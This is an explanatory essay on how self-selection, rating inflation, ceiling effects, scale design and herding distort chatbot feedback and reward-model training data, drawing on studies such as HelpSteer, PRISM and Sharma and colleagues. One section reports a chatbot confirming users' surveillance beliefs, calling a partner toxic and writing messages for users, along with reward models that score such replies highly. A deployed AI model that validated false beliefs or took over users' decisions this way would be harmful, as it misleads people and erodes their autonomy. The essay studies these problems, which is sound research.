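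Better models can also change which kinds of conversations people rate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models get better at basic tasks, fewer users complain about plain failures, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback. The share of rated conversations about software development did fall over the year. Suppose 70% of ratings for coding conversations are positive, compared with 85% for all others. If coding drops from half of the rated conversations to a quarter, the overall positive rate rises from 77.5% to 81.25%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

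The paper warns that users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are a self-selected group, and that they may be more likely to do so when Claude has been notably helpful or notably bad. This would be underreporting bias, but the researchers didn't measure it. They had a random sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from a week in December 2025, but the rated sample ended in November, and they advise against comparing absolute rates between the two. Comparing rated and unrated conversations from the same weeks would show directly which ones users tend to rate.

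### Higher approval for riskier conversations

The paper mainly studies what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to moral judgments that aren't the user's own, or to actions that go against the user's values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies were watching them. In others, it declared a user's partner toxic or wrote complete romantic messages for the user to send. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe, and in a test more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe cases were rare. In the random sample, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

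Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, and this was true for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for code can't fully explain it.

Approval differed more between types of harm when the text contained signs that the harm had already happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Those in which users had adopted judgments or taken actions that didn't fit their values scored well below average, and the users often expressed regret. This makes sense if users rate an answer by how it feels at the time. Someone who has sent a disastrous text message has a reason to complain about the chatbot, unlike someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy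 that the chatbot confirmed.

The gap could arise because people like being agreed with and told what to do, but selection could produce a similar one. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with replies that flatter them and 80% with replies that challenge them. Dissatisfied users who were challenged are angry, and are twice as likely to press a thumb as satisfied users. Dissatisfied users who were flattered are only a little uneasy, and are no more likely to press one than satisfied users. Thumbs would then be 80% positive for flattering replies and 67% positive for challenging ones, although the same share of users was satisfied with each. Some real preference for validation seems likely, but the gap in thumbs doesn't measure its size. Sharma and colleagues also note that each thumb here covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

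They then ran a test that didn't depend on who pressed a button. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to make a decision for the user, and kept the 360 most likely to get such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported disempowerment.

The test used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model scores N replies and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N means harder optimisation, because the reply is chosen from more candidates. If the reward model favours disempowering replies, their share of the chosen replies should rise as N grows. For comparison, the team added two artificial scorers, one that always picked a disempowering reply when there was one and another that always avoided them.

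With a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share changed little. The reward model still scored the disempowering reply higher in some cases. In one invented example, a user who was tired, had a report due and hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that gave orders scored 0.838, while a reply that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the orders about 73% of the time.

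The orders may not have been the worse reply, since the user had asked for them and both replies recommended food. The judging was also noisy. Some replies got different grades for no visible reason, and others because of little more than a phrase such as "you know best".

Still, the reward model was nearly neutral, unlike the users who pressed the thumbs buttons. If their higher approval came from a preference that nearly everyone shares, a reward model trained on human judgments should have learned it more strongly. The difference could be due to selection among the users who pressed the buttons, the reward model's training in honesty and harmlessness, or the use of artificial prompts chosen to be difficult. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't test what happens when a developer trains a reward model on thumbs ratings alone.

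Chatterji and colleagues divided ChatGPT messages by purpose, including "asking", where the user wants information or advice, and "doing", where the user wants a finished product such as an email or a piece of code. National Review quotes their finding that asking messages scored higher on quality, both in users' direct feedback (thumbs up or down) and according to a classifier that estimates satisfaction. The classifier is a language model that works from the messages themselves, so it doesn't need anyone to press a button. Its agreement with the thumbs suggests that selection hasn't reversed the order of these two broad groups, though the thumbs may still misstate the size of the gap. The classifier also has a selection problem if satisfied users say thank you but dissatisfied ones leave without comment.

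### Users who leave

Everyone in these studies had already chosen a chatbot and kept using it, so acquisition bias affects the sample before anyone can press a feedback button. Unlike a book buyer, who chooses once, a chatbot user decides every day whether to return, and people who dislike the chatbot stop using and rating it.

Suppose 1,000 people try a new chatbot and 600 of them like it. A month later, 90% of those 600 still use it, but only 40% of the other 400 do, which leaves 540 satisfied users and 160 dissatisfied ones. If they all rate honestly, the positivity rate is 77%, up from 60% at the start, even though neither the chatbot nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Many new users arriving at once would lower the rate again, because the ones who dislike the chatbot wouldn't have left yet. A company's positivity rate could therefore rise just because its growth is slowing.

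Li and Hitt found the opposite for books, whose ratings fell as the author's fans gave way to ordinary readers. A chatbot's ratings can fall as ordinary users join the early enthusiasts, then rise as unhappy users keep dropping out.

Different kinds of users also choose different chatbots. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations in Sharma and colleagues' random sample. According to Deming, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, much less than he had expected. One reader of his post guessed that programmers had moved to Claude and to Microsoft's Copilot. The tenfold gap between the two figures is unlikely to be explained by differences in how they were produced, although one counts conversations and the other messages, and the categories and dates differ.

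Two companies can therefore collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the same way and learn about different populations. Sharma and colleagues note that this applies to their own results, since chatbots with different personalities attract different users. A positivity rate of 80% on both Claude and ChatGPT wouldn't mean that the two were equally good, since one of the rates would depend heavily on programmers' opinions of code.

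Self-selection probably also happens within one person's use. Someone who gets two bad poems from a chatbot may stop asking for poems but keep using it for recipes. The developer then receives plenty of ratings for recipes and hardly any for poems, where the model most needs correction. Reweighting the ratings by topic helps only while some people still ask for poems, and if those people are the ones who liked their first poems, it gives their opinions extra weight.

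A chatbot can also influence which conversations take place. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which participants followed the model's own suggestion quadrupled over the study period, and that this kind of steering became more prominent after the release of GPT-4o. When a chatbot offers to draw up a meal plan, the people who accept are mostly those who want one. Their ratings of the plan leave out everyone who ignored the offer, including anyone it annoyed.

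### Volunteers outside the companies

Public sites for comparing models avoid part of this problem. On Arena, a visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, whose names the site hides until after the vote. The site picks the models, so a fan of one company can't choose to rate its products. But visitors still write their own questions, and they can leave without voting.

They have also chosen to visit a site for testing chatbots, which someone who wants help with a cover letter has little reason to do. Random pairing makes the comparison between two models fair among the site's visitors, but it doesn't make those visitors typical. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that other research has found a similar skew towards young men among contributors to human feedback datasets. Their own survey, which relied partly on AI forums, had the same skew. It matters most for questions of tone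 and taste. If voters shared a preference for long, heavily formatted answers, for example, models that write them would rank higher, however many votes the site collected.

Researchers outside the companies also rely on conversations that people agree to share. The best known collection, WildChat, gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they typed. Deming and his co-authors checked their classifiers against human judgments of WildChat messages, although they took their usage figures from a representative sample of ChatGPT's own traffic. Free access appeals most to people who would otherwise have to pay, and publication deters people with private problems. A classifier that measures satisfaction accurately in WildChat may do worse on conversations that people would never agree to publish.

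What people discuss in public can differ greatly from what they do. An article in Harvard Business Review used posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora to rank the uses of generative AI, and put therapy and companionship first. Deming reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in ChatGPT's own data. People rarely post about routine uses such as shortening an email. A forum post describes a use that mattered to someone, while the message data count every use equally. Feedback buttons are closer to forum posts in this respect, because people press them when something strikes them as worth the trouble.

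### When the worse reply gets more likes

Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 farewell messages and 10,000 factual answers, and that users can only press like or stay silent.

| | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who press like | Likes | Likes per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell | 60% | 4% | 240 | 2.4% |
| Factual answer | 80% | 1% | 80 | 0.8% |

In this example, factual answers satisfy more people, but farewells get three times as many likes. A warm goodbye invites a friendly gesture and comes when the user has nothing else to do, while someone who has just learned the boiling point of ethanol goes back to what they were doing. The likes are sincere and intentional, so a reward model trained to predict them would be correct to score farewells higher, but it would be a mistake to treat those scores as a measure of satisfaction.

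Adding a thumbs-down button wouldn't necessarily help. If 1% of the users dissatisfied with a farewell press it, farewells get 40 thumbs-down and a positivity rate of 86%. Wrong facts are more annoying, so 5% of the users dissatisfied with a factual answer might press it. Factual answers would then get 100 thumbs-down and 80 likes, a positivity rate of 44%, and the better reply would look worse than it did without the button.

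Dividing each like rate by the chance that a satisfied user presses like gives the share of users who were satisfied, which is 60% for the farewell (2.4% divided by 4%) and 80% for the factual answer (0.8% divided by 1%). But the logs contain only the like rates, not the 4% and 1% needed for this calculation. The replies can also end up in the wrong order with much less than a fourfold difference in the chance of pressing like. The farewell gets the higher like rate whenever its satisfied users are more than a third more likely to press like than those of the factual answer, because 80 divided by 60 is 1.33.

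## Rating inflation and ceilings, in markets and in scores for model responses

Scores can become uninformative even when most people rate. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where employers hire for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer can rate the worker from one to five stars, and 82% of employers have done so. In six years the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. The average rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with more than half a star of that increase in 2007.

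Workers may have improved, or employers may have lowered their standards. Only lower standards would count as inflation, and most of the study is an attempt to distinguish the two.

### How four stars became a bad score

The site shows a worker's average to future employers, so a bad score can lose the worker jobs or lower their pay. The employer who gives it may also feel guilty, get an angry complaint or find that the worker won't cooperate again. Workers can't retaliate with a bad score, because the site reveals both sides' ratings at the same time. Some disappointed employers therefore give a higher score than they think the work deserved, which raises the average. Four stars was 0.25 stars above average in early 2007 but 0.85 stars below it by 2016, when a worker with that score looked like a risk. Giving a four then did more harm than before, so more employers avoided it, and the average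 rose again.

Filippas and colleagues also put this in a mathematical model, in which both the work and the score are either good or bad. An employer who received bad work gives a good score anyway when

$$b \le c\,\Delta w$$

Here b is what the employer gains from telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker loses from a bad score, and c is the fraction of that loss that the employer feels.

The model explains why scores settle above the truth, but not why the same score does more and more harm. Suppose half of all workers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and that pay equals the expected share of good work. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good score earns 0.68 and one with a bad score earns 0.32, so a bad score lowers pay by 0.36. If employers give everyone good scores, a worker with a good score earns only the average, 0.50. A lone worker with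 a bad score still earns 0.32, so the bad score lowers pay by only 0.18. With two possible scores, then, inflation makes a bad score less harmful, which gives employers less reason to inflate, and inflation slows until it stops. In the verbal account, the harm grows because there are intermediate scores, such as a four, that can change from praise into a complaint.

### Scores that nobody else would see

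For ten months the site also asked employers for a private rating, and promised not to show it to workers or other employers. At first it asked whether they would hire the same worker again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

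From June 2014, the private question used a 0-to-10 scale. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. Better work would have raised both, so employers must have become more generous in public or harsher in private. The researchers argue that employers became more generous in public, and a second test covering the site's whole history supports this.

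In that test they trained a program to predict an employer's stars from the written comment, using only comments from the earliest quarter, and then applied it to later ones. If employers had kept their early standards, the comments from the start of 2016 would have averaged 4.25 stars, but they actually averaged 4.86. By this estimate, lower standards account for about 68% of the rise since 2006, or 57% if the program is trained on a later and larger set of comments. Both estimates are too low if written praise also became more generous. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

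Scores rose in much the same way among first-time employers, first-time workers and experienced users, and for cheap jobs, expensive jobs and the most common kinds of task. A change in who used the site therefore doesn't explain the rise either.

In March 2015 the site announced that it would publish each worker's average private score, updating it only after five new ratings so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. The private scores began to rise immediately, but the tone of the comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points, about 8% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and there was no control group because the site switched everyone at once, but its timing fits the theory. Since workers couldn't identify a harsh rater, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers mainly wanted to avoid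 hurting workers' prospects. They concede that workers may also have started asking for good private scores.

In an earlier version of the study, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) mention surveys in which some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. They also project that the average published score will reach the maximum in about seven years if it keeps rising at the same rate. But inflation slows over time in their model, which is a reason to doubt the projection.

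Average scores also rose on the four other marketplaces for which the researchers found data, including a home-sharing site and another labour market. In all of them, one person rates another. The researchers expect less inflation in product ratings, because a low score usually hurts nobody, and ratings of the books that Li and Hitt followed mostly fell.

### A thumbs-down costs nobody a job

In this respect, rating a chatbot is more like rating a book than rating a freelancer. A thumbs-down doesn't reduce anyone's pay in a way the user can see, the chatbot can't retaliate, and the next user doesn't see the rating. In the model above, c is therefore close to zero, so even a slight wish to be helpful, like that of many commenters in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, is enough to make a user rate honestly.

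Some people may still rate a chatbot generously out of politeness. A constant amount of politeness would make scores too high but wouldn't make them rise. Inflation requires standards to keep falling, and users who click thumbs up or down don't see a public average that could lower their standards. Some of the rise in Claude's positivity rate could still be inflation, but checking would require a second measure, like the private scores in the labour market.

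Annotators have their own jobs to protect. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built a public dataset of rated responses with about 1,000 annotators hired through Scale AI. Quality control included discarding the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. This gives annotators a reason to guess how their colleagues will rate, which could bring scores closer together, but it gives them no reason to rate higher.

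### Ceilings without inflation

A ceiling effect appears whenever responses are good and the scale is too coarse to show how good, even if raters are honest and haven't lowered their standards. Thumbs up or down is the coarsest scale, since a user who finds an answer adequate and one who finds it brilliant press the same button.

Suppose a user presses thumbs-up when an answer meets their personal standard, and the chance of meeting it follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. The four answers below are equally spaced in quality.

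| Answer | Quality relative to the bar | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | −1 | 27% |
| Passable | 1 | 73% |
| Good | 3 | 95% |
| Excellent | 5 | 99% |

A reward model that perfectly predicted the chance of a thumbs-up would score the passable answer 46 percentage points above the poor one, but the excellent answer only four points above the good one. If people compared the answers directly and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose the better answer in each pair 88% of the time.

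Lenient users make the problem worse. If everyone's bar were two points lower, the passable answer would get a thumbs-up 95% of the time and the good one 99%, and the gap between them would shrink from 22 percentage points to four. Leniency raises some scores more than others because it moves more of the answers into the flat part of the curve.

In theory a developer can undo the squeeze by using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward, which turns 95% and 99% back into values of 3 and 5. But at the top of the scale the correction depends on a small number of thumbs-down. Out of 1,000 thumbs, the good answer gets 47 thumbs-down and the excellent one gets seven. If one press in 50 were random, these would become 56 and 17, and the gap in log-odds would fall from 2 to about 1.3. The gap between poor and passable would stay close to 2. Stray clicks therefore distort the reward most at the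 top of the scale, where a developer with a good model most needs to see a difference.

Inflation eventually produces a ceiling as well. Between 2014 and 2016, 83% of the scores on the labour market were within a quarter of a star of the maximum. Filippas and colleagues point out that once nearly all workers have the same score, no statistical correction can recover the differences between them.

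### What raters do with a 100-point slider

A finer scale seems the obvious remedy. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and to rate more than 68,000 responses. Participants rated each response with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same ratings to tailor models to individual people.

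The scores spread smoothly over the whole range, apart from spikes at 1, 50 and 100. The slider started at 50, so the middle spike includes people who never moved it, and their scores look the same as lukewarm opinions. The spike at 100 shows a ceiling even on a 100-point scale, because someone who has already given one response a perfect score can't rate a better one higher.

On the opening turn of a conversation, participants rated up to four models, and their scores spread widely around a point near the middle of the scale. On later turns, they rated two replies at a time from the model they had scored highest. These scores clustered near the top and differed less from each other.

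A chart of the average score by turn would therefore appear to show ratings inflating within minutes. Kirk and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the later replies all came from a model the participant already liked. This resembles the acquisition bias in product reviews, and it can raise scores without anyone's standards changing. A developer who pooled the scores from all turns would also overestimate how much people like the average model.

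Participants used the slider differently, so the researchers also calculated normalised scores. They subtracted each participant's average and divided by that participant's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This makes scores from generous and harsh raters easier to compare, but it can also erase real differences. Someone might have a high average because they asked easy questions and got good answers, yet after normalising they look no more satisfied than someone who got poor answers.

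A person's score for a response also isn't entirely stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in the PRISM data where one participant had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. A 20-point gap between two responses therefore isn't always a difference in quality. The search included only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistent scores are.

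### Better responses, lower standards or different raters

Two Nvidia datasets show how hard it is to interpret a change in scores over time. Annotators for HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2, scored several attributes of each response from 0 to 4.

| | HelpSteer: mean (standard deviation) | HelpSteer2: mean (standard deviation) | Correlation with helpfulness, first and second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
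| Helpfulness | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) | 0.85, 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) | 0.63, 0.50 |

Coherence scores were close to their ceiling in the second dataset. When nearly every response reads smoothly, coherence scores do little to distinguish more helpful responses from less helpful ones, and their correlation with helpfulness fell. Correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness. Helpfulness scores were far from their ceiling and more spread out than before, so a developer who looked only at coherence would wrongly think that the models had little left to learn.

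In their HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to stronger models, which is probably right for coherence. All the responses in HelpSteer came from one model with 43 billion parameters, while those in HelpSteer2 came from a range of models with up to 340 billion, plus some written by people. But the number of annotators also rose from 200 to 1,000, the number of scores per response rose from one to at least three, and quality control became stricter. The prompts changed too, from business tasks with long documents to shorter, chattier requests that ChatGPT users had shared online.

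The small rise in helpfulness could therefore be the net result of larger changes in opposite directions. Annotators who see better responses every month may come to expect more, which would lower their scores for the same work. In the labour market, standards fell instead.

A developer can separate these effects by mixing old responses in with the new ones, without telling the annotators which is which. Suppose the old responses originally averaged 3.3 and the new ones average 3.6, an apparent gain of 0.3. If today's annotators give the old responses an average of 3.1, the true gain is 0.5, and the apparent gain was 0.2 too low because the annotators were stricter. The developer could then compare people who took part both times with those who joined later, to see whether individuals had become stricter or stricter people had joined. Neither check is easy with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons,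 because a developer can't ask users to rate last year's answers.

### Why comparisons cancel leniency

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, which avoid much of this. Suppose rater i scores a response by adding a personal amount of leniency, ℓᵢ, to its quality, q, along with some random error, e:

$$s_i(A) = \ell_i + q(A) + e_A \qquad s_i(B) = \ell_i + q(B) + e_B$$

If the rater prefers the response with the higher score, the choice depends on the difference:

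$$s_i(A) - s_i(B) = q(A) - q(B) + e_A - e_B$$

Asking raters which of two responses is better, instead of asking them to score each one, removes the effect of their leniency. A teacher who gives everyone an A can still agree with one who never gives an A about which of two essays is better. Similarly, if raters' standards fell by a point between January and June, the comparisons from both months would still be compatible.

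This works only if one person judges both responses. Suppose A deserves 3 and B deserves 3.5. If A's rater is lenient and adds one point, while B's rater is strict and takes off half a point, A gets 4 and B gets 3, so the worse response appears to win by a full point. A single annotator who saw both would choose B. Thumbs ratings are open to this error because different users rate different answers. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which Nvidia's researchers found made the scores better calibrated.

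Comparisons also leave some biases in place. The leniency in the formula cancels out because it applies equally to A and B. If a rater favors long answers or flattery, however, only one response gets the bonus, so it stays in the difference. If most raters share that bias, the reward model learns to treat length or flattery as quality.

The same subtraction that removes leniency also removes the overall level of quality. An annotator might think two responses to one prompt are worth 4.8 and 4.6, and two responses to another prompt 1.4 and 1.2. In both cases the dataset records only that the annotator preferred the first response. As the HelpSteer2 paper points out, the zero point of the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice, so a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 on another.

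This does no harm when a developer only wants to choose the best of several responses to one prompt. It matters when the developer has to decide whether an answer is good enough to send. It also matters if training improves the model on some prompts and makes it worse on others, because someone then has to decide which prompts are more important.

### Ties, and responses that are both bad

The simplest comparison makes annotators choose one of two responses, so the data can't show that the two were equally good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score both responses to a prompt and then choose between them. The researchers didn't allow ties, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences.

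A five-step scale can hide differences between responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of cases. But some of that agreement must be chance. If three annotators each tossed a coin to decide which response was "slightly better", all three would agree a quarter of the time. When there were four or five judgments, the researchers kept only the three most similar, which makes chance agreement more likely. With four coin-tossing annotators, at least three would agree in 62.5% of cases. Some of the hidden differences are surely real, but fewer than the 45.5% suggests.

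In 22% of the comparisons, the annotators' judgments averaged out to roughly zero, and the researchers left these out of training. This removes noisy examples, but a tie is also information. It shows that whatever differs between the two responses, such as length or formatting, makes little difference to people. A developer could keep it by using the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - P)$$

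where P is the predicted chance that people prefer the first response. This is smallest when P is 50%, so it pushes the two rewards together. With PRISM's slider, Kirk and colleagues counted two models as tied when their scores were within five points, a sensible precaution if small gaps are mostly noise.

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could also answer that neither response was valid, for cases where both were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. An ordinary comparison doesn't record that both responses were bad, but the researchers excluded these answers from the preference data. For the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), they dropped a whole comparison if even one annotator had given that answer. A Bradley-Terry loss can't use this answer because it needs a winner and a loser. A developer who wanted to use it would need another loss,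 such as one that treats both responses as failures.

### How much better?

Annotators for both datasets did more than pick a winner. They said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as a strength, m, of 1, 2 or 3. Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), the Bradley-Terry probability. The 2024 study compared three losses:

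$$\text{standard} = -\log \sigma(d) \qquad \text{margin} = -\log \sigma(d - m) \qquad \text{scaled} = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and the annotators called the winner much better. The standard loss is 0.31, the same as for a slight preference. The margin loss is 2.13, because its target is a lead of about three points. The scaled loss is 0.94, as if the same comparison had appeared three times in the data. Both alternatives give strong preferences more weight in training, but only the margin loss sets a target for the size of the lead.

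Strength labels bring back some of the trouble that comparisons had removed. Suppose raters differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in leniency, so that rater i gives a score of ℓᵢ + kᵢq. The difference between two scores is then

$$s_i(A) - s_i(B) = k_i\,[\,q(A) - q(B)\,]$$

The leniency cancels, but the stretch factor kᵢ remains. It doesn't affect a plain choice of the better response, but it does affect whether that response is rated "slightly" or "much" better.

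In HelpSteer3-Preference, how strongly annotators preferred one response over another may depend partly on which company hired them. In the English-language, science and coding parts, annotators, supplied by Scale AI, tended to judge one response "better" than the other. In the multilingual part, annotators from another company, Translated, tended to report no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have taught its annotators to judge boldly while the other's tended to hedge. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older source, may have been easier, so the responses really did differ less. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the first is, a reward model trained with a margin loss would learn that responses differ less in quality in Korean than in English, only because a different company hired the annotators.

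### The case for measuring strength

Developers who must trade one improvement against another need to know how strongly people prefer each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Ordinal feedback records only which of two responses is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. They prove that no method using ordinal feedback alone can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

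The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1, and the second is better on prompt 2. One developer cares mostly about prompt 1 and another mostly about prompt 2. The developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they would produce identical comparisons. Any method that uses only these comparisons must recommend the same model to both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

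In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three but is much worse overall. They also found signs of such trade-offs in real training. In one run, the model ended worse than it started on 27% of the examples they tracked, even though its average improved.

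Whitfill and Slocum argue that Bradley-Terry scores don't reliably measure strength of preference, even though a response that wins 99% of the time gets a bigger lead than one that wins 60%. First, two win rates can be almost equal when the stakes are very different. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Second, most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, which is too few to estimate a win rate for that pair.

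They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Dollar amounts have no obvious maximum, and five dollars is worth five times as much as one, whereas nobody knows how much more five stars are worth than one. Five annotators judged each of more than 25,000 pairs, and the question added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per pair. For instance, annotators would pay far more to replace a bare error message with a proper answer than to replace a definition of the nuclear family with a slightly more formal one.

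A test of the approach compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One version used only the choices and the other used the payments. The experiment was small, and the models differed on just three prompts, so annotators could judge whole models. The payment version favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases. The choice version, which had only ordinal data, favoured it in 83%, so ordinal data can mislead but was usually enough to identify the preferred model here.

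A second experiment replaced human judgments with scores from an existing reward model, and training on the size of the gap raised the average reward by 50%. This is probably the best case for cardinal data, since the simulated raters reported every gap exactly.

With real annotators the advantage was smaller. Both versions favoured the better response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% without. When the researchers weighted each case by the payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment version did worse on differences of style, as one would expect if payments shift training towards more serious problems. On Arena-Hard, an automated test against GPT-4, it won 5.9% of the time and the other version 3.8%, which is a large relative gain, although both lost nearly every time.

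The payments were hypothetical, so annotators had no money at stake. The sums are also hard to compare between annotators, because a rich or carefree annotator will name larger ones. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of that annotator's payments, which assumes that everyone cares equally about the differences they were shown. Their theorem concerns a single developer's preferences and gives no rule for combining the preferences of millions of users.

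Kirk and colleagues, who also chose cardinal scores, accept that rating on a slider takes more thought than choosing between responses, adds noise and makes people harder to compare. They used a slider anyway because researchers can always convert scores into rankings, but not the reverse.

A developer can train a reward model on both scores and comparisons. HelpSteer2-Preference contains both for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could train reward models on each and test them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Training on helpfulness scores gave 93.0%. Training on comparisons gave 91.5% with the standard and margin losses and 92.7% with the scaled loss. Training on the scores first and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss did best, at 93.7%, or 94.1% with a further adjustment.

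These differences are small, and RewardBench can't settle the argument because it measures only which response gets the higher reward. A reward model could get the size of every gap between rewards wrong and still score 100%. By 2025 the same team had stopped using RewardBench for their newest reward models, partly because the best ones scored above 95% and their scores no longer distinguished them.

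## Whether raters follow earlier ratings

On many websites, people see an item's current score before they rate it. If the score sways them, early ratings affect later ones, and a high average may partly reflect luck in the first few ratings. Ordinary rating histories can't show whether this happens, because ratings can agree for other reasons. Readers would keep praising a good comment even if none of them looked at its score, and a product's early buyers may agree because they have similar tastes.

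### One vote, added at random

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, avoided this problem by adding votes themselves. They worked with an unnamed news site where users comment on stories and vote comments up or down. Over five months, they followed 101,281 comments and gave about 6,000 of them an artificial up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared. The other 95,290 got neither, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The researchers assigned the artificial votes at random, so quality can't explain later differences between the groups.

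According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the next viewer of an untouched comment. Comments with an artificial up-vote finished with scores 25% higher on average. Comments with an artificial down-vote received more down-votes, but also more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. As a result, their average final score was about the same as that of untouched comments.

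An artificial up-vote can raise a comment's final score while a down-vote leaves it unchanged, even if people respond equally strongly to both. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that both kinds of artificial vote drew attention to a comment, so more people voted on it. Suppose an untouched comment gets 80 up-votes and 20 down-votes, a score of 60, and that an artificial vote of either kind brings in 20 more voters. If an up-vote raises the share of positive votes to 85%, the comment gets 102 up-votes and 18 down-votes, a score of 84. If a down-vote lowers the share to 75%, it gets 90 up-votes and 30 down-votes, again a score of 60. Opinion shifts by five percentage points in each case, but because most votes are still positive, the additional votes offset the down-vote's effect on the score.

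Opinion change explains at least part of the effect of the artificial votes. The researchers followed the same users over time and found that the same groups changed how often they voted up. They found little sign that the artificial votes attracted a different type of person, such as more generous voters.

Herding appeared in ratings of comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in ratings of those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The IT result is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses votes from programming forums. But some topics may have had too few comments to show an effect, and the experiment doesn't explain why topics would differ.

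*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports different results on Reddit, a much larger site. A program sampled about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments, left roughly a third of each alone, and randomly up-voted or down-voted the rest. It recorded the scores four days later. The table shows how the average final scores of the up-voted and down-voted items differed from those of the untreated ones.

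| Artificial vote | News site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +25% | +11% | No clear change |
| Down | No clear change | −5% | −37% |

At least half of all Reddit posts finished with a score of two or less, so a few enormous scores dominate the averages. Tests that compared whole distributions of scores found a difference for comments given an artificial up-vote, so "no clear change" doesn't mean that the vote had no effect.

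The two sites also displayed comments differently. Reddit puts high-scoring posts where more people see them, and most votes there are up-votes, so Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility. In a long thread, a single down-vote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default. The news site listed the newest comments first, so a vote couldn't change a comment's position. Its results are therefore better evidence than Reddit's that seeing a score changes people's opinions. Final scores alone aren't enough to separate this effect from the effect of visibility.

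### The same songs in eight separate worlds

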